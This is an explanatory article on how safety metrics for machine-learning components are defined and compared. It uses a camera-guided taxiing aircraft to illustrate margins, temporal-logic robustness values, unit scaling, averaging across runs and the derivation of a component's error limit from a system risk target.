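# Safety metrics for machine-learning components: how degrees of requirement satisfaction are measured and compared

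## What a safety metric is

A safety metric measures whether a system meets or violates a safety requirement, and by how much. Engineers use safety metrics to decide whether a machine is fit for use, to choose between designs, and to detect problems during operation. This has become harder since machine learning entered cars, aircraft and medical equipment. Testers can check conventional software against its specification, but software that learned from examples rarely has a complete one because, as Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, nobody can write down the correct output for every possible input except in trivial cases. Engineers therefore have to rely on measurements and decide which ones to use.

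A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the processing that directly surrounds it. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) includes in the component the pipeline that turns raw data into the model's inputs, the trained model, and any step that converts its outputs for the rest of the system. The surrounding steps can change what counts as a failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) discusses an aircraft warning system that recognises "no entry" signs at airports. Its network checks one image at a time, but a later step confirms a sign only after weighing twelve images, so the system can still give a warning if the network misses the sign in one image.

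A safety requirement states what a system or component must or must not do to prevent harm to people. It can apply at several levels. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car whose detection component must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. For the neural network inside that component, the requirement becomes a rule that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person. Engineers can easily test this rule on images, but whether it protects anyone depends on whether they translated the original requirement correctly.

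Requirements also assume an operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system has to work, such as location, weather, speed and traffic. Burton writes this as a contract in which the outputs must satisfy certain guarantees whenever the inputs satisfy certain assumptions, with no guarantees for other inputs.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

An aircraft can steer itself along a runway using a camera, a neural network and a controller. The camera photographs the ground ahead, the network estimates from each picture how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the controller turns the estimate into a steering command. Boeing has worked on an experimental system of this kind, with a network called TaxiNet, and it has become a common test case in papers such as *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) and *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception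 Agents* (2025). The version used here comes from *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024), which used a smaller public network in a flight simulator. The network is the learned component. The operating domain covers the time of day, the cloud cover, and the position and heading from which the aircraft starts. The safety requirement is that the aircraft stay within 5 m of the centreline.

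The safety metric is then the margin, the distance between the measured value and its limit:

margin = 5 m − actual distance from the centreline

The margin is 4 m when the aircraft is 1 m from the line, 0.5 m when it is 4.5 m away, and −1 m when it is 6 m away. A positive margin means room to spare, and zero or below means a violation. (Sharifi and colleagues use the opposite sign, actual distance minus 5 m, so in their paper zero or above means a violation.) Aircraft at 1 m and 4.5 m would both pass a yes-or-no check, although the second is close to a violation.

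A margin is always measured against a particular requirement. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) studies the same taxiing task but counts a failure only at 10 m from the centreline, where the aircraft leaves the runway. An aircraft 6 m from the centreline has a margin of −1 m under a 5 m limit and 4 m under a 10 m limit. Sharifi and colleagues also limit the heading to within 5 degrees of the centreline, and combining metres with degrees requires a separate formal rule.

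### The network's error and the aircraft's margin

The network's estimation error is the difference between the distance it estimates and the actual distance. The margin doesn't include any estimate, and the error can be large when the margin is wide or small when the margin is narrow.

A small estimation error can violate the requirement when a larger one does not. Suppose the aircraft is 0.5 m to the right of the centreline and the network briefly estimates 3.5 m, an error of 3 m. The controller steers left harder than it needs to, but the next images yield better estimates and the aircraft settles down with metres to spare. Now suppose the aircraft is 4.7 m to the right and still pointing outwards. A correct estimate would turn it back at 4.9 m. The network instead estimates 4.3 m, an error of only 0.4 m, so the controller steers slightly too weakly and the aircraft reaches 5.1 m before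 turning back. The margin falls to −0.1 m, which violates the requirement.

Those figures are invented, but Chakraborty and colleagues found both patterns in simulation. They calculated which starting positions would eventually take the aircraft off the runway, and compared them with the positions where the network's error exceeded a threshold. The two sets did not match. The aircraft taxied safely from some positions with large errors, but left the runway from others where the error stayed below the threshold, because small mistakes cascaded. Changing the threshold did not fix the mismatch.

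One possible reason is that their steering command depends only on the sum of 0.74 times the estimated distance in metres and 0.44 times the estimated heading in degrees. If the network's distance estimate is 1 m too high and its heading estimate is about 1.7 degrees too low, the errors cancel and the steering is still correct.

A network's output can also look perfect when it is badly wrong. In many of Sharifi and colleagues' simulations, the system mistook an imaginary line for the centreline and taxied along it. The imaginary line was parallel to the real one and more than 5 m away. When an aircraft is on such a line, its estimated distance is near zero but its margin is negative, so the actual distance has to come from a source other than the network, such as satellite positioning.

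Road vehicles show the same split. Sharifi and colleagues describe a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but keeps a safe distance from it, so nobody is in danger. In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) explain that a car must detect a pedestrian crossing in front of it but can miss a vehicle 50 m behind it driving the other way without consequence.

Performance metrics are not enough to assess safety because they measure how often or how closely a model's outputs match the right answers, whatever the consequences of its errors. Recall, for example, is the share of real objects that a detector finds. If a scene holds ten objects and the detector misses one, recall is 0.9, whether the missed object is a pedestrian or a distant car. Measures of how well a predicted box fits an object have a similar limitation. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) shows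 two predictions with identical standard scores, one of which is safer than the other.

The same formula can define a performance metric or a safety metric, depending on the requirement it is used to check. Pai calls a performance requirement safety-related if it traces back to a safety requirement on the larger system, so that breaking it can contribute to a hazard. A miss rate in a benchmark table, for example, is a performance metric, but it can serve as a safety metric for the component if engineers derive a limit for it from the risk of collision. In practice, much testing never links metrics to system safety in this way. Lewis and colleagues asked a small sample of 22 practitioners which properties they test, or should test, and the answers leaned clearly towards performance. Accuracy alone made up about 19% of the 128 answers, roughly three times the share of any other property.

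A system can also become safer without its network becoming more accurate. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) define safety by a set of states that a car must stay out of, such as being half a lane width or more from the lane's centre. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended in a safety violation, they inserted a step between the recognition networks and the controller. The step works out which real situations could have produced the current reading and has the car respond to the riskiest of them. With the networks unchanged, the car then stayed safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios.

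### Margins, failure rates and test scores

Safety metrics come in three forms, and much confusion comes from treating them as interchangeable.

The margin at one moment is the most detailed measure. It changes from second to second, and its smallest value over a trip determines whether the trip meets the requirement, so one second at −0.1 m is enough for a violation.

A failure rate is the long-run share of demands, hours or miles in which the system violates a requirement. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* states the taxiing requirement in nearly this form, as the probability that the aircraft eventually reaches an error state. Aviation guidance also uses rates, and Pai cites a limit of one in a thousand per flight hour for failures with minor effects. A rate is easier to compare with a society's tolerance for accidents than a margin in metres, but it leaves out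 near misses. For example, three trips with smallest margins of 3.8 m, 0.2 m and −0.4 m are counted as one violation in three trips, which doesn't show that the second trip nearly failed.

In principle the rate is a weighted sum over everything the system might meet:

failure rate = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is how often the situation x occurs in the operating domain, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails in that situation and 0 if it does not. Burton warns that nobody knows P(x) for a setting as complicated as a public road, so every measured rate is an approximation. Suppose the taxiing aircraft fails on 1% of day trips and 10% of night trips. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 5.5%. The same aircraft and network would fail on 1.9% of trips at an airport where 90% of trips take place by day, and on 8.2% at a freight airport where 80% take place at night.

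The remaining form is a single score that summarises results on a test set, a fixed collection of examples. Recall is one such score. Another is the failure rate on test examples, which engineers use as a stand-in for the real failure rate. Some scores include a judgement about harm. Gamerdinger and colleagues' score runs from 0 to 1 and weights a missed object by how urgently the car needed to detect it and how severe a collision would be. The worst miss counts sixteen times as heavily as an ordinary one, so that many harmless successes cannot hide it. This weighting makes the score more relevant to safety than recall, but also makes it depend on the weights the designers chose. A score of 0.87 has no physical meaning, unlike a distance of 0.5 m from the limit, and somebody still has to decide what score is good enough.

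### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Any of these numbers can come from two different kinds of test. In an open-loop test, the component works through recorded data, and its actions do not affect future states, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. For the taxiing aircraft, engineers would film a human pilot's runs, feed the images to the network and compare its position estimates with the recorded positions. This kind of test is inexpensive, and anyone can repeat it exactly.

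In a closed-loop test, the network's outputs affect how the system moves. The camera takes a picture, the network estimates the distance, the controller steers the aircraft, and the next picture depends on the aircraft's new position. A mistake therefore affects later inputs, and can grow or die out.

Suppose the human pilot was on average 0.3 m from the centreline. A program that ignores the camera and always outputs "0 m" has an average error of 0.3 m on those recordings, which may be lower than the error of a network that uses the camera. In a closed-loop test, the program would never correct the aircraft's position, and a gust of wind could push it off course. *LaWanle* (2026) reports a similar problem in driving research, where a common open-loop error measure favours models that simply extrapolate the car's current motion.

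*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the open-loop error of seven driving systems, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, with their closed-loop driving scores. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a better score, and with so few systems this result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The system with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score. An open-loop score that checks for collisions and for leaving the road tracked the closed-loop score much more closely, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems, though some systems still ranked differently on the two scores. The most cautious system fell from third on the open-loop score to fifth on the closed-loop score, largely because the latter penalises slow driving. The drop is little evidence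 that the system is dangerous, since a closed-loop score can also measure things other than safety.

Closed-loop tests are also limited because most take place in simulators. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a good result in simulation cannot by itself establish how the system will behave on real roads.

### What a safety metric has to do

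Three demands run through the evidence on safety metrics: a metric should track harm, allow fair comparison, and be predictable in time to act.

A metric tracks harm if people are safer when it improves. Even the taxiing margin only approximates this. Sharifi and colleagues based the 5 m limit on the aircraft's size and speed, but an aircraft 6 m off the line on a wide, empty runway would not hurt anyone. Component errors track harm less closely, but engineers can make them track it better by weighting each error by its consequences. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, trained a vision system for avoiding other aircraft this way and reduced collision risk by 37% compared with a baseline.

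A comparison of two systems is fair only if a difference in their scores reflects a difference between the systems. Wang and colleagues report a driving system that scores 65.89 under one set of closed-loop rules and 73.86 under another, because the rules treat slow driving differently. If the higher score were compared with another system's score under the stricter rules, the gap would partly reflect the difference in rules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* therefore advises comparing results only within the same test protocol.

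Prediction matters because a violation that engineers discover afterwards is already an accident or a near miss. Sharifi and colleagues take 3 seconds as the minimum time a person needs to take over, so they try to forecast the metric at least that far ahead. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m per second and pointing 6 degrees away from the centreline drifts outwards by about half a metre every second. It uses up a 1 m margin in two seconds, before the pilot can react. The warning therefore has to come while the margin is still above 1.5 m, when the aircraft is less than 3.5 m from the centreline and still meets the requirement.

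## Formal theory: computing and comparing margins

The taxiing aircraft has two limits, 5 m for distance and 5 degrees for heading, so it has two margins in different units. Combining them into a single number for the whole trip requires a rule. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that vary over time, provides one. An engineer writes the requirement as a formula, and a program evaluates the formula on the recorded trip and returns a robustness value, which extends the idea of a margin from one condition to a whole requirement.

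Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, developed the rule for a closely related language. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, extended it to signal temporal logic. Fainekos and Pappas begin with the requirement that a signal that drops below −10 rise above 10 within two time units. They plot two signals that meet this requirement, but one barely meets it and fails when a little noise is added.

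### From one condition to a whole requirement

The calculation starts with single conditions and builds up from there:

- **One condition:** the value is the margin, so "distance below 5 m" has the value 5 m minus the distance.
- **"Not":** reverse the sign.
- **"And":** take the smaller value, because failing either part is enough to fail.
- **"Or":** take the larger value, because meeting either part is enough to pass.
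- **"Always":** take the smallest value over the time window.
- **"Eventually":** take the largest value over the time window, because one good moment is enough.

The taxiing requirement is "always (distance below 5 m and heading below 5 degrees)". The table applies it to an invented trip of five steps.

| Step | Distance | Heading | Distance margin | Heading margin | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
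| 1 | 1 m | 1° | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 m | 2° | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.5 m | 2° | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 m | 4.8° | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 m | 2° | 4 | 3 | 3 |

"Always" takes the smallest number in the last column, so the robustness value is 0.2. The trip meets the requirement, and the heading at step 4 sets the value.

The same rules cover requirements about recovery. Suppose that whenever the aircraft is more than 4 m from the centreline, it must be less than 2 m away at some point within the next two steps. At each step, the logic treats "if X, then Y" as "not X, or Y". At step 3 the aircraft is 4.5 m out, so "not more than 4 m" has the value −0.5. For "eventually less than 2 m", steps 3 to 5 give −2.5, −1 and 1, and the largest is 1. "Or" takes the larger of −0.5 and 1, which is 1. The same calculation gives 3, 2, 1 and 3 at the other steps. The whole requirement takes the smallest of these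 values, which is 1 m.

Traffic rules need more nesting. *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, by Gressenbuch and Althoff, expresses German motorway rules this way, partly to obtain inputs for a neural network that predicts violations. Its safe-distance rule applies to every vehicle ahead in the same lane, except one that has just cut in. "Every vehicle" works like "and", so the result is the lowest value among those vehicles.

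### What the sign and the size guarantee

Fainekos and Pappas prove that a signal meets the requirement if its robustness value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. A value of zero is inconclusive. For example, an aircraft exactly 5 m from the centreline has a margin of zero under both "at most 5 m" and "less than 5 m", but it meets only the first limit. Counting zero as a violation is the cautious choice.

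The size of the robustness value r also guarantees that any other signal that stays closer than |r| to the recorded one at every moment gets the same verdict. Donzé and Maler state this separately for each quantity that the requirement compares with a limit. For the taxiing trip, any trip whose distances differ by less than 0.2 m and headings by less than 0.2 degrees at every step also meets the requirement. If engineers can show that sensor noise or a light wind changes the trip by less than these amounts, they don't have to test each disturbance.

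The guaranteed margin is often smaller than the true one. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and is required always to lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Any value between −2 and 2 is acceptable, so the signal could move by almost 2 in either direction. But the computed margin is only 1, because each range on its own has a margin of 1 and "or" takes the larger of the two. They also describe a requirement that no signal can violate, "at least 0 or at most 0", for which the same signal has a value of zero. A low value can therefore come from the way a requirement is written, so two systems' values should be compared only under the same formula.

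Fainekos and Pappas prove that a positive value is exact for requirements that use only "and" and "always", such as the taxiing requirement. The 0.2 is therefore the true distance to violation, since another 0.2 degrees at step 4 would bring the heading to its limit.

The guarantee covers only the moments in the recording. To extend it to the time between samples, engineers must show that the signal cannot change by more than the robustness value between consecutive samples, and that some timing conditions hold. The taxiing trip fails this test badly because its heading went from 2 to 4.8 degrees in one step. It could have passed 5 degrees just after step 4 and come back before step 5.

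The robustness value also contains no probabilities, so it gives the size of disturbance that a trip can absorb but not how often larger disturbances occur. An aircraft with a value of 0.2 in still air may be less likely to leave its limits than one with a value of 1 in gusts. This matters for learned components because their errors can be large. Sharifi and colleagues' system followed an imaginary centreline more than 5 m from the real one, an error that a guarantee against shifts of 0.2 m would not have covered.

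### Metres against degrees

The 0.2 in the taxiing example is in degrees, but the calculation compared it with 0.5 m as if both were plain numbers. If the engineers record distance in kilometres, the distance margins become 0.004, 0.003, 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.004. The smallest margin is then 0.0005, set by distance at step 3 instead of heading at step 4. The change of units changes nothing physical and leaves the sign of the result the same, but it changes the size of the result and the apparent weak point.

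Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* that a value which mixes units has no direct physical interpretation, and that the standard definition has this limitation. For example, Gressenbuch and Althoff's formula for detecting when a car cuts in takes the minimum of a sideways distance in metres and a heading in radians. One radian is about 57 degrees, so a car changing lanes normally has a heading of a small fraction of a radian, and the heading would usually be the smaller value.

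Mixed units can also make tests less effective. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) studies programs that search for a violation by changing a car's throttle and brake inputs to lower the robustness value. One requirement is that the car's speed must exceed 20 whenever the engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute. In other words, the engine must run at 4,000 or below, or the speed must exceed 20. At 3,000 revolutions per minute and a speed of 30, these two conditions have values of 1,000 and 10. "Or" takes the larger value, so changes in speed don't affect the result and can't guide the search. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would raise the first value to 60,000 and make the problem worse.

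Zhang and colleagues keep the two values separate. Their program works on one condition at a time and chooses between them using a unitless measure, the proportion by which each value has already fallen. When they multiplied outputs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, it made almost no difference to their method. The method helps find violations, but it doesn't produce a single number for comparing two systems.

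**Dividing by a reference value.** A common remedy is to divide each margin by a reference quantity in the same unit. Chalupa and colleagues suggest known operating bounds, and *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a nominal scale for each condition. Dividing by a positive number never changes a margin's sign. If the reference is the limit itself, the tightest distance margin in the taxiing trip becomes 0.5/5 = 0.1 and the tightest heading margin becomes 0.2/5 = 0.04. Heading sets the minimum again, and measuring distance in kilometres no longer changes that.

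But the choice of reference is a judgement. If the engineers instead divide by the largest values they expect to see, say 30 m and 10 degrees, the tightest margins are about 0.017 for distance and 0.02 for heading, so distance sets the minimum. Dividing by the limit treats using 90% of the distance allowance as equal to using 90% of the heading allowance, and engineers would need to justify that from the consequences of each.

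Dividing the margin by the limit also works only for quantities with a natural zero. If a component must stay below 20°C and is at 15°C, its margin is 5/20 = 0.25 of the limit. In Fahrenheit, the limit is 68 and the reading is 59, so the same margin is 9/68, or about 0.13 of the limit.

Scaling margins by a reference that varies between trips can also change their order. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) scales robustness values to lie between 0 and 1, using a range that depends partly on the signal itself, and warns that the scaled values of two signals may not be in the same order as the original values. For example, a margin of 2 m on a range of 10 m gives 0.2, while a smaller margin of 1 m on a range of 2 m gives 0.5.

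**Weighting by severity.** Engineers may want violations of a serious requirement to count for more than violations of a minor one. Multiplying the margin by a weight achieves this when the margin is negative, but it also enlarges positive margins. With a weight of 3, a margin of −0.1 becomes −0.3, as intended, but a margin of 0.1 becomes 0.3, which makes the more serious requirement look further from violation. Negative and positive margins therefore need separate treatment. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) sets every positive value to zero and compares only the violations.

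**Ranking the requirements.** Halder and colleagues also object to weights because the right ones depend heavily on the scenario and people easily misread them. They rank the requirements instead, so nobody has to decide, for example, how many metres of lane departure equal one collision. In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Its requirements, in order of priority, are to avoid a collision, make progress and stay in its lane. A manoeuvre that leaves the lane to overtake ranks above one that stays behind the obstacle, and both rank above one that collides, even if that one never leaves the lane.

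Under strict ranking, a manoeuvre that violates the top requirement by 3.005 ranks above one that violates it by 3.006, even if they violate the next requirement by 100 and 2 respectively. Halder and colleagues therefore group violations into bands, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h can count as the same and exceeding it by 10 km/h as much worse. Choosing the edges of the bands requires judgement, and moving an edge can reverse the order of two manoeuvres.

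### What the minimum leaves out

An aircraft that exceeds its limit by 0.1 m has a robustness value of −0.1, whether it does so for one second or for a minute. Halder and colleagues drew 21 possible paths for a car overtaking a broken-down vehicle. When the car was already out of its lane, the 11 paths that steered it back all had the same robustness value, because their greatest departure from the lane was the same. A planning program that relied on this value could not distinguish a quick return from a slow one.

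The "eventually" operator has the same weakness. Donzé and Maler show three signals that must rise above zero at some point before a deadline. One stays positive for much of the period, another has a short spike, and the third almost misses the deadline. All three have the same highest point and therefore the same robustness value.

They address this with a second measure, time robustness, which is how far events could shift in time without changing the verdict. If an aircraft must be back near the centreline within 10 seconds, returning for good after 9.5 seconds leaves half a second to spare, while returning after 4 seconds leaves 6. But time robustness ignores how far the aircraft strayed. When Halder and colleagues had a simulated car make way for an ambulance using only a measure of this kind, the car drove off the road and did not return.

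**Averages over time.** A plain average won't do, because good moments can cancel out a violation. Five margins of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1 m have an average of 3 m. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid this by using two formulas. For n margins that must all be positive:

if all are positive: value = ((1 + m₁)(1 + m₂) … (1 + mₙ))^(1/n) − 1

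if any is zero or below: value = (sum of the negative margins) / n

The sign of the value still correctly shows whether the requirement is met, and its size now depends on every time step. Suppose one trip has a margin of 0.1 at one step and 0.8 at the other four, while another has 0.1 at all five. The minimum is 0.1 for both trips, but the new value is about 0.63 for the first and 0.1 for the second. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023) adopts the same averages for another formal language because a value based only on the most critical points can be "very pessimistic".

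Averaging has drawbacks too. Mehdipour and colleagues must first rescale every signal to lie between −1 and 1, which again requires choosing reference values. Averaging over a long trip also dilutes violations. A single margin of −0.5 gives a value of −0.1 over five steps but only −0.001 over 500. When Halder and colleagues apply one averaging measure to two requirements, one violated by 100 and the other met by 0.1, they get −50, which understates the violation by half and does not show which requirement failed.

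**Smoothing.** Programs that optimise a design often need a measure that changes smoothly, which a minimum doesn't. A common substitute for the minimum is

−(1/β) · ln(e^(−βm₁) + … + e^(−βmₙ))

where a larger β gives a closer match. With ten margins of 0.2 and β = 10, the result is 0.2 − ln(10)/10, or about −0.03, which signals a violation that did not happen. The matching substitute for the maximum can be wrong in the more dangerous direction. If ten values are all −0.2, it gives about 0.03, so an "eventually" requirement appears to pass although no moment met it. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) shows that one such measure gives reliable signs only as its smoothing parameters approach infinity. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024) gets round this with a smooth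 function that always has the same sign as the minimum. For a safety decision this matters more than smoothness, and engineers can always recompute the exact minimum once the optimisation has finished.

A cumulative measure combines the depth and duration of a violation by adding up its size over time. An aircraft that is 1 m over its limit for one second and an aircraft that is 0.1 m over for ten seconds both score 1 metre-second. Violations with the same score can differ in severity, depending on what lies beyond the limit. If there is a ditch 0.5 m past it, only the first aircraft would reach it.

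Halder and colleagues combine depth and duration for each condition separately, then use the ordinary minimum and maximum for the rest of the formula. This keeps the correct sign and lets users trace a bad value to its cause. Someone must again choose a weight, in this case for how much duration counts relative to depth. The method adds little computing time. For the lane-keeping requirement, the calculation took about 1.6 microseconds instead of 0.9, and total planning time rose by about 6%.

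### When "twice as safe" means something

Whether it makes sense to call one value twice another depends on the scale. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens set out the usual distinctions in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, but the zero point is a convention, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so statements like "twice as long" make sense.

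Some numerical safety scores are only ordinal. Halder and colleagues convert each manoeuvre's ranked violations into one whole number. In their overtaking example, the best manoeuvre gets 5, one that stays in its lane but makes little progress gets 20, and one that collides gets 48. These scores cannot be read as showing that the collision is 2.4 times as bad as the lack of progress, because their sizes depend on how many bands the designers gave each requirement. A different choice of bands can even change the order.

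Criticality Metrics' *Safety Potential (SP)*, an entry in an online catalogue of driving-safety measures, labels the measure's output as ordinal. For each of two vehicles, the measure takes the time the vehicle needs to stop minus the time until their paths would cross. It then combines the two differences with a formula whose exponent the user chooses. Although the results are in seconds, even the order of two scenes can depend on the exponent. If the differences are 3 and 4 seconds in one scene and 4.5 and 1 seconds in another, an exponent of 1 adds them, giving 7 and 5.5 seconds, so the first scene looks worse. An infinite exponent takes the larger difference, giving 4 and 4.5 seconds, so the second looks worse.

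Averaging ordinal scores is risky for the same reason. Suppose one system scores 4 on nine runs and −0.5 on the tenth, and another scores 0.5 on all ten. The first has the higher average, 3.55. If the designers relabel −0.5 as −50, the order of the scores doesn't change, but the first system's average drops to −1.4, below the second system's 0.5.

Differences between margins in metres can be compared, because 2 m is the same distance anywhere on the scale. Ratios are less useful because they depend on the limit. Under a 5 m limit, aircraft at 1 m and 3 m from the centreline have margins of 4 m and 2 m, so the first has twice the margin of the second. Under a 10 m limit, their margins are 9 m and 7 m, and the first has only about 1.3 times the margin. Twice the margin also doesn't mean half the danger, because the calculation doesn't link metres to the chance or severity of harm.

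A failure rate is measured on a ratio scale, since zero means no violations at all. If one system violates a requirement once in 1,000 hours and another twice, we can say that the first violates it half as often. The rates must refer to the same requirement and operating domain, and the unit of exposure also matters. Suppose the first system drives at 20 km/h and the second at 50 km/h. The first then has one violation in 20,000 km and the second one in 25,000 km, so the first is better per hour but worse per kilometre. Inferring "twice as safe" from "half as many violations" also requires the two systems' violations to be equally harmful on average.

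Success rates can obscure the ratio between two systems' failure rates. A system that succeeds on 99.8% of trips fails twice as often as one that succeeds on 99.9%, although the two percentages look almost identical.

### Two systems over ten runs

A test usually includes many runs, so engineers have to summarise again, this time across runs. Suppose engineers record the smallest distance margin on each run of the taxiing aircraft. System A has nine runs with a margin of 4 m and one with −0.5 m. System B has ten runs with a margin of 0.5 m.

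| Summary | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 3.55 m | 0.5 m | A |
| Median margin | 4 m | 0.5 m | A |
| Worst margin | −0.5 m | 0.5 m | B |
| Violation rate | 10% | 0% | B |
| Mean of the worst 10% | −0.5 m | 0.5 m | B |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 1.75 m | 0.5 m | A |

The mean margin is a poor guide here because large margins in nine runs can offset a violation in a tenth. The worst-case margin avoids this problem, but it depends on a single run and tends to fall as engineers carry out more runs. A system tested 1,000 times may have a lower worst-case margin than one tested ten times simply because it had more chances to fail.

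A tail average, which finance calls expected shortfall or conditional value at risk, is the mean of the worst results, such as the worst 5% or 10%. It reflects how bad the bad runs are without relying on just one. However, the size of the tail can decide whether A or B is better. B is better by 1 m with a 10% tail, but A is better by 1.25 m with a 20% tail, which includes one of A's 4 m runs. Engineers should therefore fix the size of the tail before they see the results. Even then, a tail average has the same fault as the mean if a good run in the tail offsets a violation. Averaging only the depth of the violations avoids this fault, and gives 0.05 m per run for A and zero for B.

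B's violation rate of zero is also sensitive to the choice of limit, because all of its runs come within 0.5 m of it. If the safe limit turns out to be 4.4 m, B violates it on every run, while A still violates it on only one. If the limit is 5.6 m, neither system violates it. Reporting the violation rate at several limits would show this sensitivity. Ten runs are far too few to establish a low failure rate, whatever the limit.

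Engineers can sort both systems' margins from worst to best and compare them pair by pair. If one system is at least as good in every pair, it does at least as well on every summary in the table, so the choice of summary makes no difference. B has the better worst run, but A is better in the other nine pairs, so choosing between them requires deciding what matters. For a safety requirement, a violation should normally weigh more than spare room. That would favor B, but B has so little room that it would be wrong to call it safe on that basis.

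### Partial satisfaction of a goal

Requirements engineers faced a similar problem with goals that a system may only partly satisfy. In *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering* (2004), Emmanuel Letier and Axel van Lamsweerde propose describing the degree of satisfaction with probabilities of measurable quantities instead of an abstract score. For an ambulance service, the quantity might be response time, and the degree of satisfaction would be the share of calls that an ambulance reaches within a set number of minutes.

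The taxiing requirement can take the same form. Engineers might ask for a margin above zero on at least 99.9% of trips and a margin above 1 m on at least 95%. In the ten runs, A has a positive margin on 90% and more than 1 m on 90%, while B has a positive margin on 100% and more than 1 m on none. In these runs, A misses both targets and B misses only the second. Shares of trips are on a ratio scale and don't mix metres with degrees, and a large margin on one trip cannot cancel a violation on another.

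The method still depends on people choosing suitable thresholds and targets, and on knowing the probabilities. But it also connects a system's goals to the parts that have to achieve them, because Letier and van Lamsweerde write equations that relate the measurable quantities in a high-level goal to those in its subgoals. An ambulance's response time, for example, is the sum of the times taken to handle the call, send out a vehicle and drive. If engineers know the distribution of each of these times, they can calculate how often the whole response will be late, or work backwards from a target for the whole response to a limit for one step.

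## Mathematical derivation: from a system's safety target to a component's error limit

An ambulance service can divide its response-time target among the steps of a response because the times add up, but a learned component's errors combine in more complicated ways. Whether a detector that misses one image in ten is good enough depends on what the rest of the system does with its outputs and on whether the misses are isolated or consecutive.

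Engineers often set a component's error limit without deriving it from the system's safety target. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, discuss an earlier template for arguing that a self-driving car is safe. Its sample claims include that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that the detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template doesn't show how the detector's 87% affects the crash rate. More generally, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, write that it is often unclear how to choose a target value for a safety metric.

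Pai works through the full derivation for one component, the network that recognises "no entry" signs for an aircraft's emergency braking system. The derivation starts from the risk that aviation authorities accept and ends with the share of images in which the network may miss a sign.

### From accepted risk to missed signs

Aviation engineers first assess how severe each failure would be, because severity determines how often it may occur. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an illustrative table for an aircraft that lands by camera. A wrong pitch angle would be catastrophic, so its limit is 10⁻⁹ per approach. A wrong latitude would be hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷, and failing to detect the runway would be major, with a limit of 10⁻⁴. Pai's system only supports the crew during taxiing, and a malfunction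 of its alert counts as minor, with an accepted risk of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

The sign detector can't have all of that allowance, since other parts can also cause the alert to fail. Engineers divide the allowance using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and branches down into its possible causes. If any one cause is enough to produce the event ("or"), its probability is roughly the sum of the causes' probabilities, as long as the causes are rare. If several causes must occur together ("and"), their probabilities multiply, provided the causes are independent.

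The top event in Pai's tree is an alert that malfunctions, either by sounding unnecessarily or by failing to sound when the crew needs it. The causes include a fault in the unit that displays the alert, random hardware failures, and a wrong decision by the braking controller, which can result from wrong information from the sign detector. The derived limit for the detector is 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

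The two limits have different units, so they can't be compared directly. With one taxi operation per flight, the detector would use a fifth of the allowance on a one-hour flight and a tenth on a two-hour flight. Pai's calculation also treats a taxi operation as one approach to one sign. If the aircraft passed three signs, the limit for each would need to be about a third as high.

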